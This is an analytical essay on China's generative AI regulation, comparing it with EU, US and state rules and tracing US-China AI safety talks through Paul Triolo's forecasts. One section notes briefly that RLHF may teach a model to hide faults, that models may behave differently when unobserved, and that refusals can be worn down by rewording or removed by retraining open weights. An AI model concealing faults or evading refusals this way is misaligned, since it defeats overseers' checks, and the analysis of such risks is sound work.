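In late 2023 the best Chinese models were still less capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, according to L-squared, who could not say how much of the gap came from compliance rather than other factors such as talent. In July 2026 Triolo told aiproem that DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, were among the "top four global frontier AI labs", along with Anthropic and OpenAI. He gave no measure for this ranking, which leaves out Google. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they remain some months behind the strongest American models.

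Chinese labs have advanced under the rules, but the rules may still have slowed them considerably. A lab could lose a tenth of its engineers' time to political alignment and still catch up if it gained more from talent, investment and published research. Measuring the effect would require knowing how much staff time and computing power the labs spend on political alignment, or how the same model performs with and without it.

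The labs' progress does not refute Toner either. She was judging the data requirements in the draft, which the CAC relaxed before they took effect. No one knows what would have happened under the original text.

The leading labs are also a poor sample for judging how much the rules burden developers. DeepSeek and Zhipu had the money and staff to comply, while a start-up that gave up during registration would not appear in any ranking. The rules may even have helped the large developers. Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the authorities block foreign services that break Chinese rules, which leaves domestic companies with less competition at home.

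## Comparison with Western regulation, and what the rules do for AI safety

### The forecast of divergence

In his April 2023 article for The China Project, Triolo described Beijing's approach to AI as "much more proactive" than those of the European Union and the United States. The EU was putting its rules into one broad law, the AI Act, while the US had no comprehensive programme of legislation or regulation. He expected the regimes to move further apart, and thought generative AI would diverge faster than some other technologies. Chinese developers had to handle political alignment, and US export controls were pushing them towards different chips.

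He did not welcome this, telling Kuo that August that governments would struggle to regulate AI as it spread to developing countries if Chinese companies led in some fields under rules unlike anyone else's. On security, he argued that neither country is likely to surprise the other with a secret advance while researchers publish and meet, but that this protection weakens once they stop. He therefore wanted Chinese companies and regulators in the global debate, and saw watermark standards as a practical place to start. That choice made sense because the AI Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-made content.

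Sheehan's 2023 Carnegie study contrasts China's "vertical" rules, each written for a single application such as recommendation feeds or deepfakes, with the EU's "horizontal" AI Act, which covers AI in general and imposes heavier duties on riskier uses. Officials can write a vertical rule faster and reuse its tools in the next one, as the CAC did with the algorithm registry. But a vertical rule may not fit newer technology, as happened when the deep synthesis rules did not fit chatbots. The EU had a similar problem. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them before adopting the Act in 2024.

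The Interim Measures have since blurred Sheehan's distinction. Generative AI has so many uses that a rule for it comes close to a rule for AI in general.

### What a developer must do before release

The table compares what a large developer must do before it offers a powerful new chatbot to the public.

| Jurisdiction | Duties before release | Who tests the model | Official power over the release |
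|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and filing | The company, then the provincial and central CAC | The company must wait for approval |
| European Union | Technical documentation; for the most powerful models, also risk assessment and adversarial testing | The company | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| US federal government | None in general law; an executive order invites developers to give early access | The company, and federal agencies if it agrees | No licensing law, but the government has used export controls |
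| California | Published safety framework, and a transparency report by the time of release | The company | No approval needed |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework | The company | No approval needed |

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act requires a conformity assessment, a stricter check before sale, only for high-risk uses such as recruitment, so an ordinary chatbot does not need one.

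California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also rely on disclosure. Both put their main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

US federal policy has changed most since Triolo's comparison. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. Agencies will use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the process covers, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). Triolo appears to have written this briefing with Alvin Graylin, another fellow of the society's China centre. In a June 2026 article for The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize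 AI Labs?*, Triolo called the arrangement "state access without formal state control".

On 9 June the US company Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against sensitive requests about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government went further and issued an export-control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved US users, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

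Triolo thought that officials, cloud companies and the developer had improvised the decision, and that nobody had settled who had the authority to make it. He also cited reports that AI executives now believed the government expected early access to their models, even though the order described this access as voluntary. He saw this as the start of an informal review before release.

China and the US have therefore moved closer in that both governments now intervene before a release. But CAC officials check whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable, while the US process tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. A developer that passed one test would learn little about its chances in the other. Triolo's forecast holds for the content of the rules, but his 2023 article did not anticipate that Washington would start controlling releases.

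### Political alignment and dangerous behaviour

Triolo wrote in 2023 that political censorship was "to some degree an extension of the broader alignment problem". If so, Chinese developers' experience with censorship should also help them make models safe, though how much it helps depends on the type of danger.

The methods carry over best to preventing misuse, where a person asks for something the model should not provide. A classifier can learn to recognise questions about nerve agents much as it learns to recognise questions about Tiananmen. Asia Society notes that Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a classifier for nuclear topics. Developers can also use RLHF and filtered training data for both purposes.

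AI safety needs a higher refusal rate than China's standard requires, since the standard passes a model that answers up to 5% of the questions it should refuse. A political slip may embarrass the company, but a single useful answer about a weapon could do lasting damage. If every rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who tried 14 rewordings would probably get an answer.

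Keyword lists carry over poorly to AI safety because a programmer who wants to repair a security flaw uses much the same words as a hacker who wants to exploit it.

A refusal test also shows only which requests a model will answer. To learn what it can do, testers have to give it a hard task, such as breaking into a practice network, and see how far it gets. Testing capabilities is especially important for open-weight models, which many leading Chinese developers publish, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing.

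Censorship methods help least when the danger lies in the model's own conduct. A censor can judge an answer by reading it, but an AI agent on a long task can do harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. RLHF rewards what human raters see, so a model might learn to hide a fault instead of avoiding it. Researchers need other methods to detect this, such as examining the model's internal workings or checking whether it behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved. Political alignment could also make a model less honest, because it trains the model to withhold what it has learned.

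The Interim Measures also apply too late to prevent some of these dangers, because someone could steal a model, or its developer could lose control of it, before any public release.

### Little protection, or a base to build on

Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's recent AI rules give the public little protection. In her view, the Interim Measures and local AI legislation mainly signal to the industry that the state wants growth and help companies and officials coordinate to pursue it. She thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but could leave regulators behind when accidents happen. The CAC softened its draft Measures, which supports her reading, though it kept the political requirements.

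Others see the rules as a foundation for work on AI safety. Sheehan argues in his Carnegie study that each rule gives Chinese officials experience and tools for the next. In *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority*, MacCarthy treats China's generative AI rules and their later updates as a basis for serious exchanges with the US on safety. The CAC already tests public chatbots before release, so it could add tests of whether they help with weapons or cyberattacks without building a new system. In its 2024 requirements, TC260 advised developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no tests for these risks.

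Zhang is judging what the rules do now, while Sheehan is considering how officials could use them. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether the CAC would use its powers for anything other than controlling content. Its place in the party system gives some reason to doubt that it would, since its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. Asia Society also finds that China still has no agency with clear power to evaluate the most dangerous capabilities.

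### Chinese safety institutions

In August 2023 Triolo told Kuo that China lacked a "huge independent AI safety community" like those in the US and Europe. He said Chinese companies were concentrating on research and on applications that would make money. He could recall only one Chinese professor who had signed one of that year's open letters about the dangers of AI, and he thought the professor was from Tsinghua University.

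China has since expanded its guidance and institutions. TC260 issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and published version 2.0 with the national computer emergency response centre a year later. The new version covers loss of human control and the use of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also introduces a system for grading risks. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks, meaning those from the most capable models. However, the framework is guidance and does not require developers to pass a test for these dangers before release.

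The China AI Safety and Development Association, unveiled in February 2025, connects universities, laboratories and think tanks. It does not test models itself, though several members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a group that links Chinese and foreign safety researchers. The nearest US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models under voluntary agreements with leading developers. According to Asia Society, Chinese evaluators do not appear to work as closely with their country's labs as CAISI does with developers.

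Triolo's 2023 judgement is therefore out of date on size but less so on independence, because many of the association's members are state bodies or closely tied to the state. His own view had also changed by July 2026, when he told aiproem that he had met many Chinese safety researchers, found them thoughtful and thought China led in some areas.

### Triolo's case for a minimal agreement

Grace Shao began that interview by asking about a Reuters report that Beijing was restricting foreign access to Chinese models. Triolo believed the headline was premature. He thought officials were holding preliminary discussions with the labs and had not decided which models to control or how. He expected them to act eventually, because Chinese open-weight models were approaching the abilities in hacking and biology that had alarmed Washington.

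He also thought that governments in both countries had too few people who understood the technology and were falling badly behind it. In 2021 he had predicted that Chinese regulators would avoid such a lag, at least on data and algorithms. Asia Society calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who can test a model are usually not the ones who can decide what happens to it. In the US, CAISI has the most expertise in testing but no power over releases. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. China spreads authority among the CAC, the industry and planning ministries, the security services and the army.

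Triolo proposes a minimal framework that both countries could accept. His agenda in The Cairo Review includes tests for dangerous capabilities, notice before the release of high-risk systems, protection against model theft and a way to report incidents. He also wants red lines on mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and help with biological weapons. He does not expect the countries to stop competing. He told aiproem that he does not expect a pause in development either, because nobody would agree to one or know how to decide when to restart.

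He fears that talk of a race will make even this much impossible. If American labs present safety as a reason to keep China behind, he argues, Beijing will treat safety standards as containment. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* quotes his objection that an Anthropic policy memo failed to explain how cooperation on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the US, takes nearly the opposite position, doubting that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead.

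The record so far does not settle this. The presidents agreed to talk in May 2026 while the US still restricted its most advanced chips, so the controls did not prevent a dialogue, though they may limit what it achieves. Triolo's firm advises semiconductor companies, which can lose sales under such controls.

### Distrust of the dialogue

Sceptics think a dialogue could backfire, and even its supporters are wary of trusting China, as Semafor reported after the May summit. The last attempt, a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, gives the sceptics some support. The Chinese side concentrated on attacking US restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Some of the Americans complained privately that China had sent mainly diplomats and policy officials. Asia Society blames both governments, saying neither delegation came from institutions with technical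 capacity and authority over frontier models, but MacCarthy and Schonander say the US did send technical experts.

The sceptics also doubt that China would accept limits it could not easily escape. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* observes that Beijing hesitates to offer the transparency and restraint that arms control depends on. Beijing may see proposed deals as a hidden attempt to hold China back. It also prefers forums that it leads, including a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. A critic can reasonably suspect that China wants influence over the rules more than limits on its own labs. Triolo's account of US labs working with intelligence agencies gives Chinese officials similar grounds for suspicion.

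Distrust is a stronger objection to some of Triolo's proposals than to others. A red line on model capabilities is worth little unless each country can check what the other has built, and Triolo does not explain how they would do this. Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. MacCarthy and Schonander favour this approach, which they explain as each country improving its own testing and sharing methods without making its actions depend on the other's. They think Triolo's red lines and crisis mechanism go beyond what the next phase of talks can deliver.

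The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to part of what he wanted. In September 2026 they held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The official wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also provides for further exchanges on AI's risks and benefits but sets no red lines.

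Before the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do that without trusting each other much. In September, according to the same report, President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.
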